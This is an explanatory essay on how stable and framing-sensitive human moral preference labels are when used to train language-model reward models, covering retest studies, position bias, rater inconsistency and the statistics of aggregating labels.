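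Choosing and rating gave similar results in both sets of experiments, so a developer who shows raters two answers together will probably get similar preferences whether the raters score both or pick one. Lemli and Landy's samples were too small to rule out a modest difference between the two methods.

### Does comparison improve moral judgment?

The main argument for joint judgment is that it gives people more information. A person who sees only the less painful treatment may not realise that choosing it would cost lives. Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite research in which joint judgment reduced the influence of emotion and encouraged more deliberate reasoning. In one of their examples, one job offer pays people $75,000, the same as similar candidates, and another pays them $85,000 but pays similar candidates $95,000. People tend to prefer the equal offer when they see one offer at a time and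 the higher salary when they see both. Seeing both makes it obvious that taking the equal offer means giving up $10,000 to avoid earning less than somebody else.

Joint judgment also helps people notice their own inconsistencies. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants reconsidered pairs of cases they had rated inconsistently. They removed the difference completely in 52% of pairs when both cases were on one screen, and in 38% when the cases were on separate screens. Showing participants their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent produced no clear further improvement. Some participants acknowledged an inconsistency but kept it.

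That experiment used pairs of cases that deserved the same verdict, so bringing the ratings together was an improvement by a clear standard. No such standard exists for two chatbot answers that differ in honesty and kindness. Seeing both may help a rater notice the trade-off, but the rater still has to decide how to weigh honesty against kindness.

Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that joint judgment is not simply more reliable than separate judgment. The contrast between two options can give a feature too much weight, even one that will hardly affect people after they choose. He thinks people can be manipulated whether they judge options together or separately. In one of his examples, reported by Marginal Revolution, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has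 no convictions. People tend to value the second candidate more when they judge each alone, but prefer the first when they compare the two. The comparison makes the difference in jobs vivid, but it does not show that the conviction matters less.

The trolley results support Sunstein's caution. Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants may have abandoned the Double Effect because it is hard to state, which is a poor reason to think it false. Many philosophers accept it after long reflection. When people compare options, they seem to favour reasons they can easily count or put into words, which are not always the best ones.

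Sunstein concludes that the right method depends on the purpose. This is a problem for preference labels because a rater normally sees two answers, while the eventual user sees one. A rater might prefer an answer with six warnings to one with three because it looks more careful, but a user who sees only the longer answer may find it tiresome. A developer who wants to know how users will react could usefully check the comparisons by asking some people to judge single answers.

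### Asking which option is worse

A developer can ask raters which of two answers is better or which is worse. Anyone who picks A as better should pick B as worse, but in 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people do not always answer this way. His experiments, described in *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021), paired an "enriched" option, which had more good features and more bad ones, with an "impoverished" one. Shafir proposed that people give more weight to good features when choosing and to bad features when rejecting, so an enriched option can get extra votes under both questions. An answer that gives excellent advice in an insulting tone might then seem both better and worse than a bland one.

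Attempts to repeat Shafir's result have mostly failed. Many Labs 2, a large project, found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a database of replications. Chandrashekar and colleagues ran a close replication with 1,026 people and did not find consistent support for the result either.

In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) reply that some of the original features had changed meaning, so what seemed good in 1993 might now seem bad, or the reverse. They obtained the original results with new versions that used updated features. Their objection to reusing old materials is reasonable, but they wrote the new versions after seeing the old ones fail, so an independent test would be more convincing. For now, a developer can't assume that "which is worse?" will bias labels in a predictable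 direction. Asking some raters "which is worse?" and others "which is better?" would show whether the answers mirror each other.

### Repeating the same choice over days

The experiments so far changed how people saw the options or gave their answers. Two studies instead repeated the same moral comparison many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their second study, the patients could differ in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of those pairs appeared twice in every session, of which three had an obvious answer and three were contested.

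For each pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, and a person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. The 52 people in the analysis averaged about 99% on the obvious pairs and 86% to 88% on the contested ones. An earlier study with 19 people found similar results for obvious pairs and 90% to 95% for the rest, though only one of the remaining pairs really divided the participants.

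Stability of 86% does not mean a flip rate of 14%. If *s* is a person's stability on a pair, the chance that two of their answers, picked at random, will differ is:

2*s*(1 − *s*)

A person's two answers to the same pair differ when one is their usual choice and the other is not. For someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time, the chance of this is 24%. Some participants were perfectly stable and others were close to 50%, and after accounting for that spread, the average chance for the contested pairs is about one in five. This average is the figure to compare with the 14% of verdicts that crossed the midpoint in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of sacrificial dilemmas.

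People do not seem to have changed their choices because they were rushing. On the contested pairs, they took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, and scored the patients using those weights. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the person's choice was. This fits the idea that people waver when they have little reason to prefer either option.

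Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed a larger group of 404 people over three to five sessions and described the patients by eight features. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. The rate was lowest when one patient was ahead on seven features and behind on one, and higher when the advantages were evenly divided. More than 1,400 people had started the study, and those who left early or failed attention checks may have been less consistent than those who remained.

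Both teams also tested whether models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions would make the same decisions. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. But models trained on answers generated by a fixed rule agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. More than half of the disagreement might therefore have arisen even if people had been perfectly consistent. Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the trend was weak.

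Keswani and colleagues then tested how well models predicted answers that were left out of training. They compared people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with people for whom both were relatively stable. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group when each person had a separate model, and 5 points higher when a single language model was trained on everyone's answers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would change on another day. But in three of four tests, error for the unstable group also rose with the number of questions since training, which suggests that their way of deciding had changed.

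The choices alone cannot show whether such a change was an improvement. Many of the more stable participants relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of reading the other features. A developer would want to keep the change in the first case and ignore it in the second.

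### How much could the side of the screen explain?

Both kidney studies randomized which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features. Someone who picked the left-hand patient when undecided would seem to change their mind, so the flip rates combine position effects with all other causes of change.

The results still limit how many answers the side of the screen could have decided. Because sides were assigned at random, about half of the answers decided by side alone would have gone to the patient the person chose less often. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, 12% to 14% of answers on the contested pairs went to that patient. The side can therefore have decided at most about twice that share, or roughly a quarter of the answers. On the obvious pairs, the limit is about 2%.

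The actual effect could be anywhere below these limits. A habit of picking the patient on the left would have the most influence when two patients seem equally deserving, so either this habit or indecision could explain why people change their answers more often on contested pairs. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing how often people change their answer when the patients swap sides and when they stay in place.

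## How stable are the human labels used to train language models?

A developer has to show the same person the same two answers twice to find out how often raters would change a preference label. Most datasets contain few such repeats because the money could pay for new comparisons instead. When a project collects several labels for one comparison, they usually come from different people.

Developers often report how well raters agree, but, as with the trolley verdicts, agreement is a poor guide to stability. Reproducible averages don't measure stability either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, split its labels into random halves and found nearly identical average preferences in each, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. Individual raters could still have changed many of their answers if asked again. Both halves also used the same interface, so any bias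 from the interface would appear in both.

### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test of label stability. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The model wrote one answer with personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

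Some of the other 32% may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. If they all switched, and every comparison was equally hard, a single label would match the person's more frequent choice about 80% of the time, since two labels would then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The labels would be less stable than the contested kidney choices, where two answers from the same person differed about one time in five. Chatbot answers are longer than patient profiles and differ in more ways, so a rater may notice different things on each reading.

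Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and they asked everyday questions rather than moral ones. They also chose answers to their own questions, so they probably knew what they wanted better than a rater who judges answers to a stranger's questions.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In the other, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Each person rated every prompt only once.

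Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched for prompts that were nearly the same. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They paired two prompts that the same person had rated if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

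By this test, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain because a check on a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, with the same similarity threshold, gave 54.9%. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These percentages are not flip rates, because scores of 70 and 85 count as inconsistent although both are favourable, and many of the paired items differed in content. The two answers were essentially identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the other 71, a rater may have had good reason to prefer one answer. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so two similar prompts may also be versions of one request that were meant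 to differ in harm.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent score

In the 44 clearest PRISM cases, the same person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | What they think happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference but had to give a score | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
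| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater was confused or inattentive | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

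The types call for different remedies. A developer could discard non-attitudes and fix a confusing task, but constructed preferences may still partly reflect what the rater cares about.

However, Ghafouri and colleagues inferred the types from the content and the scores, without asking the raters. They looked for non-attitudes where the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so they unsurprisingly put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in that category. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and they classed three of these as constructed and one as genuine. Because they selected cases with large gaps between scores, the sample also can't be used to estimate how often people gave the same score twice.

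Some of the gaps may come from using a 100-point scale. A rater who thinks a greeting is adequate might give it 50 for being ordinary one day and 100 for having no faults the next. This change in score would not affect a pairwise choice between the greeting and a worse answer.

### Does rewording a request change how harmful it seems?

All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words. On these three, 70.8% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

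| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

The first two requests produced large gaps about equally often. For the reactor, the first wording seemed 15 points more harmful on average, so part of the shift was systematic. For the app, however, shifts in opposite directions almost cancelled out.

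It is unclear how much of this the wording caused, because there was no retest on identical prompts to show how many scores would have moved by more than 30 points anyway. One researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent, and the decisions are open to dispute. Two prompts about an app were treated as equivalent, although one asks how to find weaknesses "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". In a pair about self-injury, however, Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference in harm.

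They judged that the prompts in the other four pairs did differ in harm. In 7.9% of these observations, the rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points above the more harmful one. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. This is harder to explain as a reasonable response to wording, though the rater may have misread a prompt or made a mistake.

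Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people themselves, and one of two rewordings reliably changed the average harm rating. The sample is too small to show how common the effect is.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Raters' errors would matter less if they were equally likely to make a prompt seem more or less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they are not. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

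inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts. The more consistent half of raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Inconsistency correlated strongly with lower average harm ratings (−0.65).

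But this ratio does not compare repeated ratings of the same prompt, and a high value can reflect careful judgment. Suppose several prompts concern self-harm. A rater who gives them all 90 because of the topic will have a low ratio. A rater who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods will have a higher ratio and a lower average. The correlation may therefore arise partly because people who judge by topic are stricter than those who judge each request separately.

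Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated five-rater panels and used a score of 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two figures. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the raters at random would also have changed some close verdicts, but the analysis doesn't include that comparison.

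### What filtering removes

A filter that keeps the stricter half of the raters will make a dataset stricter whether or not it removes any error. Li and colleagues, who treat disagreement about harm as information about people's values, found that raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters might not exclude any recognisable group, but it could still exclude people who think more requests are acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve the trained model.

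Other filters remove comparisons on which raters disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five labels for most comparisons and kept the three most similar. They dropped the 10% of comparisons where even these three were far apart and the 22% where the average preference rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise was inevitable, since removing labels that disagree increases agreement even if the raters are guessing.

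*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead filtered by strength of preference, training and testing its reward model only on "much better" choices because the slight preferences had proved less stable. Both methods can give a developer cleaner data, but they are likely to discard difficult moral comparisons, where people disagree or have only a slight preference, leaving the reward model with fewer of these examples to learn from.

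Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers measure stability by repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater gives the same answer 85% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a rater who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters by reliability.

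### Would raters notice if someone changed their answer?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters catch mistakes when asked to confirm or explain their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to explain why.

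Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none of their four swaps. In one example, a participant chose an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written explanations suggest that some people remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of cases the explanation fitted the person's original answer, and in 21% it fitted the swapped one. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed and assumed the website had made a mistake.

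The experiment cannot show how often people would change their choice, because participants chose before the swap and did not compare the same pair again. Wu leaves that measurement to future work. The page also displayed only one answer, so participants had to recognise it from memory. Still, the experiment shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the label it accompanies is correct.

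Most of the material did not concern moral questions, and people may notice more when their own values are involved. In earlier research that Wu cites, researchers reversed people's answers to a survey of moral attitudes, and the participants detected between a third and a half of the reversals. But they were reading their own opinions, which are probably easier to recognise than a chatbot's answer to a stranger.

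### Does the side of the screen affect the label?

If software randomly chooses which of two answers appears second, a general habit of choosing the second answer will make second answers win more than half the time. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, whereas one of the AI judges tested chose it more than 60% of the time. The human result is good evidence against a shared preference for one position, but some people could still favor the first answer and others the second if these habits cancelled out.

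Wang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. This may be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. When the raters scored each answer's helpfulness, the second also scored higher more often (39.3% to 33.9%). A real difference in quality would produce this result, but the raters could see both answers while scoring, so position may have influenced these scores too.

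A more direct test is to show the same pair again with the sides reversed. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) did this for 10% of its comparisons of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. But each verdict was a majority vote of three people, which can hide changes in individual labels. If every comparison were equally hard and nobody chose a tie, the majority could give the same verdict 90% of the time even if individuals did so only about 76% of the time.

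*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) found less stability when people compared answers to factual questions. In 20% of pairs, people contradicted themselves by choosing the same side after the two answers were swapped. That figure includes only the side for which this happened more often, so the total for both sides is between 20% and 40%. Choosing at random would produce contradictions in about half of pairs.

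Neither study also showed pairs again with the sides unchanged, so their results mix position effects with ordinary indecision. They also provide little evidence about moral comparisons. Watts and colleagues asked about health, finance and culture, and for ethical reasons used a language model to judge toxic answers. The closest evidence on moral comparisons still comes from the repeated kidney choices, where the side of the screen could have determined at most about a quarter of the answers on contested pairs.

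### Instructions and the order of the queue

There is even less evidence on instructions and item order, though researchers have studied both for other kinds of labels. The subtitle of Kern and colleagues' *Annotation sensitivity* (2023) states that training data collection methods affect model performance. Beck and colleagues followed in 2024 with research on item order. Neither project asked people to choose between two chatbot answers to a moral question.

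Wu cites Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), who found that simple changes to wording or display shifted raters' choices when they labeled preferences. This is the most direct evidence that instructions can influence the labels, but it doesn't show how large the shift would be for moral comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing some raters "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and others "How dangerous is this prompt?" A developer might use either wording, but "dangerous" may make raters think more about physical injury than about harms such as humiliation.

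No experiment appears to have tested whether earlier items in a queue change moral preference labels. A rater who has just read a request for help building a bomb might judge the next answer, about storing fireworks, more harshly. A developer could test for this without collecting extra labels by shuffling the queue separately for each rater and recording the order.

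## Does combining many labels remove the instability?

Developers can combine labels in two ways. They can have several raters judge the same pair of answers and take the majority verdict, or they can collect one label per pair and rely on the reward model to combine them, since its scores must fit thousands of labels at once. Both methods tend to cancel out random errors but not systematic ones, and many real disturbances are a mixture of the two.

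### Random slips

Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and each rater has the same chance *e* of recording the wrong answer by accident. The labels for A come from raters who prefer A and record it correctly, plus raters who prefer B and slip:

observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If 60% of raters prefer A and 15% slip, 57% of the labels favour A. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

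observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Slips shrink the lead but cannot reverse it while *e* is below one half. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same formula for direct preference optimisation, where random slips pull the model's learned preferences towards 50–50.

A smaller lead takes more labels to tell from chance. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead's size, so a slip rate of e multiplies it by about 1/(1 − 2e)². A slip rate of 15% roughly doubles the number of labels needed, and a rate of 30% multiplies it by more than six.

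Retests give a rough estimate of how many extra labels are needed to make up for raters' slips. If a rater judges the same pair twice and slips independently each time with probability e, the two labels differ with probability f = 2e(1 − e), and the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2f). In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of verdicts reversed within about a week, which would raise the number needed by about 40%. In the contested kidney choices, two answers differed about one time in five, which would raise it by two thirds. Even the 32% in the small retest of chatbot comparisons would less than triple it. These figures count every change of mind as a slip, but they suggest that a developer can collect enough labels to outvote ordinary wavering.

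A developer who knows the slip rate can also undo the shrinkage. In the example, (0.57 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.30) recovers the original 60%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which builds the same correction into the training objective, and suggests that slip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real datasets. The correction does not reduce the number of labels needed, because dividing by 1 − 2*e* magnifies chance fluctuations along with the lead. It also requires a value for *e*. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes in its proofs that the developer knows the rate, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data left out of training.

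This depends on slips being equally likely in both directions. Suppose B is the more cautious answer and tired raters tend to pick it, so that 30% of those who prefer A record B, but only 5% of those who prefer B record A. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, they produce 42 labels for A, and the other 40 raters add 2. A then gets 44 labels to B's 56, even though most raters prefer A and both slip rates are well below one half.

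### A habit of choosing one side

A position effect favours one of the two answers on a screen, A or B, but a developer can make it favour the other by swapping their positions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the probability that a rater picks A is σ(d + b) when A is on the favoured side and σ(d − b) when it is on the other, where *d* is the amount by which A's score exceeds B's and *b* is the advantage of the favoured side.

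With d = 0.5 and b = 1, A wins 82% of comparisons when it appears on the favoured side and 38% when it appears on the other. If A appears equally often on each side, it wins 60% overall, compared with 62% if raters favoured neither side. Without this balance, A would lose its majority if it appeared on the favoured side in fewer than about 28% of comparisons.

Balancing always keeps the winner and always shrinks the margin. To see this, write u = exp(d) for the odds that A would win without a position effect, and k = (exp(b) + exp(−b))/2, which is greater than 1 whenever *b* is not zero. Averaging the two probabilities and simplifying gives:

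balanced odds = u × (u + k) / (1 + ku)

If A is the better answer, *u* is greater than 1. The fraction is then less than 1, because 1 + ku exceeds u + k by (u − 1)(k − 1), which is positive. So the balanced odds are lower than *u*. They are still greater than 1, because u² + ku is greater than 1 + ku. In the example, the odds fall from 1.65 to 1.48, and a reward model fitted to the balanced labels would put the answers about 0.40 points apart instead of 0.50.

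*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple approximation for this shrinkage when two answers are nearly equal. Balancing multiplies score differences by about 1 − D², where D is the share of choices that go to the favoured side when the answers are equally good, minus the share that go to the other side. In the example, D is 73% − 27%, or 0.46, so differences shrink by about a fifth. If raters picked the favoured side 90% of the time, only 36% of the difference would remain.

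They tested the approximation on AI judges, some of which strongly favor one position. One chose the first answer in more than 99% of comparisons shown in both orders. Across the 15 judges they could check, the measured shrinkage matched the prediction almost exactly. Position seems to affect people far less. If the side decided a quarter of the answers on contested kidney choices, the highest share consistent with the data, D would be 0.25 and balancing would shrink the score difference by about 6%. Randomly assigning sides therefore removes nearly all of the problem for human moral labels.

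The developer can recover the remaining margin by recording which side each option appeared on and adding *b* to the fitted formula. Statisticians have had such models since the 1970s, but *DIAL* (2026) notes that they can separate the two effects only if the data contain the right comparisons. If A always appears on the left, the developer can estimate only the sum of *d* and *b*.

Leaving out the position term can also make a rater look careless. When Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly 20 AI judges responded to quality, one judge ranked 19th without the term and 15th with it. A developer who dropped the least responsive raters could lose people who notice quality well enough but favour one position.

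Another option is to show the same rater both arrangements. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) does this with AI judges. If a judge's verdict on a pair reverses, the paper reports that pair separately instead of averaging the two verdicts, because a reversal means the judge cannot resolve the comparison. It counts the two arrangements as one observation, since treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

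### A wording that every rater reads

Suppose 48% of raters would prefer A under a neutral instruction, but the instruction they read raises this to 60%. The table shows the chance that a panel's majority picks A.

| Raters on the panel | Neutral instruction (48% prefer A) | Slanted instruction (60% prefer A) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 65% |
| 11 | 45% | 75% |
| 101 | 34% | 98% |

A larger panel is more likely to find the true majority for B under the neutral instruction, but more likely to miss it under the slanted one. Correcting for random slips makes the error larger, since a developer who assumed a 15% slip rate would adjust the observed 60% up to 64%.

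In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting is not enough to make votes independent in this sense. Jurors who never speak to each other still share evidence, language and surroundings, which can lead them into the same error.

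Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. Raters share an instruction the way jurors share evidence. If four out of five reasonable instructions would lead most raters to the correct label, a developer who picks one at random has at best an 80% chance of a correct majority, however many raters read it.

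These theorems assume that one answer is correct whatever the voters decide, which many people would dispute for moral questions. But the argument also works if "correct" means the answer most voters would give under a neutral instruction, provided such an instruction exists.

Pairwise comparison does protect against one kind of bias that raters share. An instruction that makes raters equally harsher on both answers leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. An instruction affects the label only if it favours one answer, for instance by drawing attention to caution.

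The slant may also come from the answers themselves. One answer about an operation might mention that 90% of patients survive, and another that 10% die. If *v* is the value of an answer's content and *w* the advantage it gets from its wording, raters respond to the sum:

P(A over B) = σ((v_A + w_A) − (v_B + w_B) ± b)

Swapping sides changes the sign of *b* but leaves each *w* attached to its answer. Suppose A's content is worth 1.0 and B's 0.8, but B's wording adds 0.5. Raters will prefer B 57% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score B higher. To separate content from wording, a developer needs the same content in different wordings, so that *v* stays fixed while *w* changes. Someone still has to decide whether the wording should count, since a gentle way of giving bad news may be part of what makes an answer good.

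### Mixing wordings and orders

A developer might hope to avoid a slanted instruction by using several. The philosophers' answers to the disaster problems, where 79% chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, show what this achieves. If a share *x* of raters reads about deaths:

share choosing the gamble = 0.79x + 0.32(1 − x)

A majority chooses the gamble once *x*, the share of "die" versions, passes 38%. The gamble gets 41% when a fifth of the versions say "die" and 70% when four-fifths do. An even mix gives a narrow majority of 55.5%, but that figure is the philosophers' preference only if the two wordings shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that they do.

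Having every rater answer under both descriptions would not give a cleaner average, because the first answer affects the second, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found.

If a person picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it seems reasonable to treat this average as a weak preference for A and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right when the contexts bring out different considerations that the person cares about, but they object when the choice depends on surface wording or presentation order, which a model should not learn. Averaging is also easier to defend if the mix of contexts in the labelling task resembles the mix that users will meet, but a developer who has written five paraphrases has little reason to expect this.

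Shuffling the order of cases has the same problem. In Wiegmann and colleagues' five-case experiment, the average rating of Switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. Counterbalancing these gives 3.38, slightly on the disapproving side of the six-point scale, but people who judged Switch alone gave it a clearly approving 4.45. Averaging does not cancel this order effect because the earlier cases only lowered the rating of Switch.

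A rater's queue is an extreme version of this, because in a shuffled queue of 200 comparisons, each one comes first for only one rater in 200. Almost all of its labels therefore come from people who have just judged something else. Shuffling separately for each rater prevents any particular neighbour from influencing every label, but the overall mix of items still can. If a third of the items are requests for dangerous information, they may affect how raters judge the rest. A developer could estimate this effect by comparing labels from the start of the queue with later ones, or by putting the same comparison into queues with different contents.

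### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

Shared influences are often weaker than a 12-point shift in every label. They may only make raters' errors slightly more alike. Survey statisticians measure the consequences with an effective sample size. If *n* labels have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of this many independent labels:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

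The formula follows from the variance of an average, which correlation multiplies by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is 20 at a correlation of only 0.05. At that correlation, ten raters count as about 7 independent ones, a hundred as 17, and a thousand as 19.6.

A single shared instruction is enough to create such a correlation. Suppose a developer picks one at random from many reasonable instructions, and the choice typically moves support in a close contest by 11 percentage points. The labels of any two raters who read the chosen instruction then have a correlation of about 0.11²/0.25, or 0.05. A thousand raters with the same instruction therefore estimate the average verdict across instructions about as precisely as 20 raters who each read a different one.

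Spreading labels over several instructions is therefore much more efficient than collecting more labels under one. With the same 11-point variation, an estimate from 10,000 labels under a single instruction would typically be about 11 points off the average across instructions, while an estimate from 400 labels divided equally among 16 instructions would typically be off by about 4. This assumes that the 16 instructions are a fair sample. If they all come from the same writer and share that writer's slant, they will reduce the error less than 16 independent instructions would.

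Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of correlated errors in AI judges. Nine models from seven developers each answered 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

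More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each rater's error rate from the pattern of agreement and gives better raters more weight, did slightly worse than a simple majority on these questions. Across four datasets, the best reliable method closed only 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated panel of independent raters. When most raters make the same mistake, the pattern of agreement makes them look accurate.

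Kohli estimates that ten human labels on such questions are worth between four and six independent ones. This probably understates the effect of shared influences, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If a question's wording misled most of them, their answer still counted as correct.

This difficulty is greater for moral labels. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows how to estimate ρ from the number of correct attempts at each problem, but a comparison between a frank answer and a kind one has no answer key. If 80% of raters choose the kind answer under a single instruction, we can't tell from the labels whether they share a value or a reaction to the instruction.

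### What a single score does with several frames

The examples so far concern one pair of answers, but a reward model has to score many answers at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something affects raters' choices but isn't included in the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. Their examples include the rater's identity, passing irrationality and the criterion a rater was asked to apply. A frame also fits the definition if the developer doesn't record which version each rater read.

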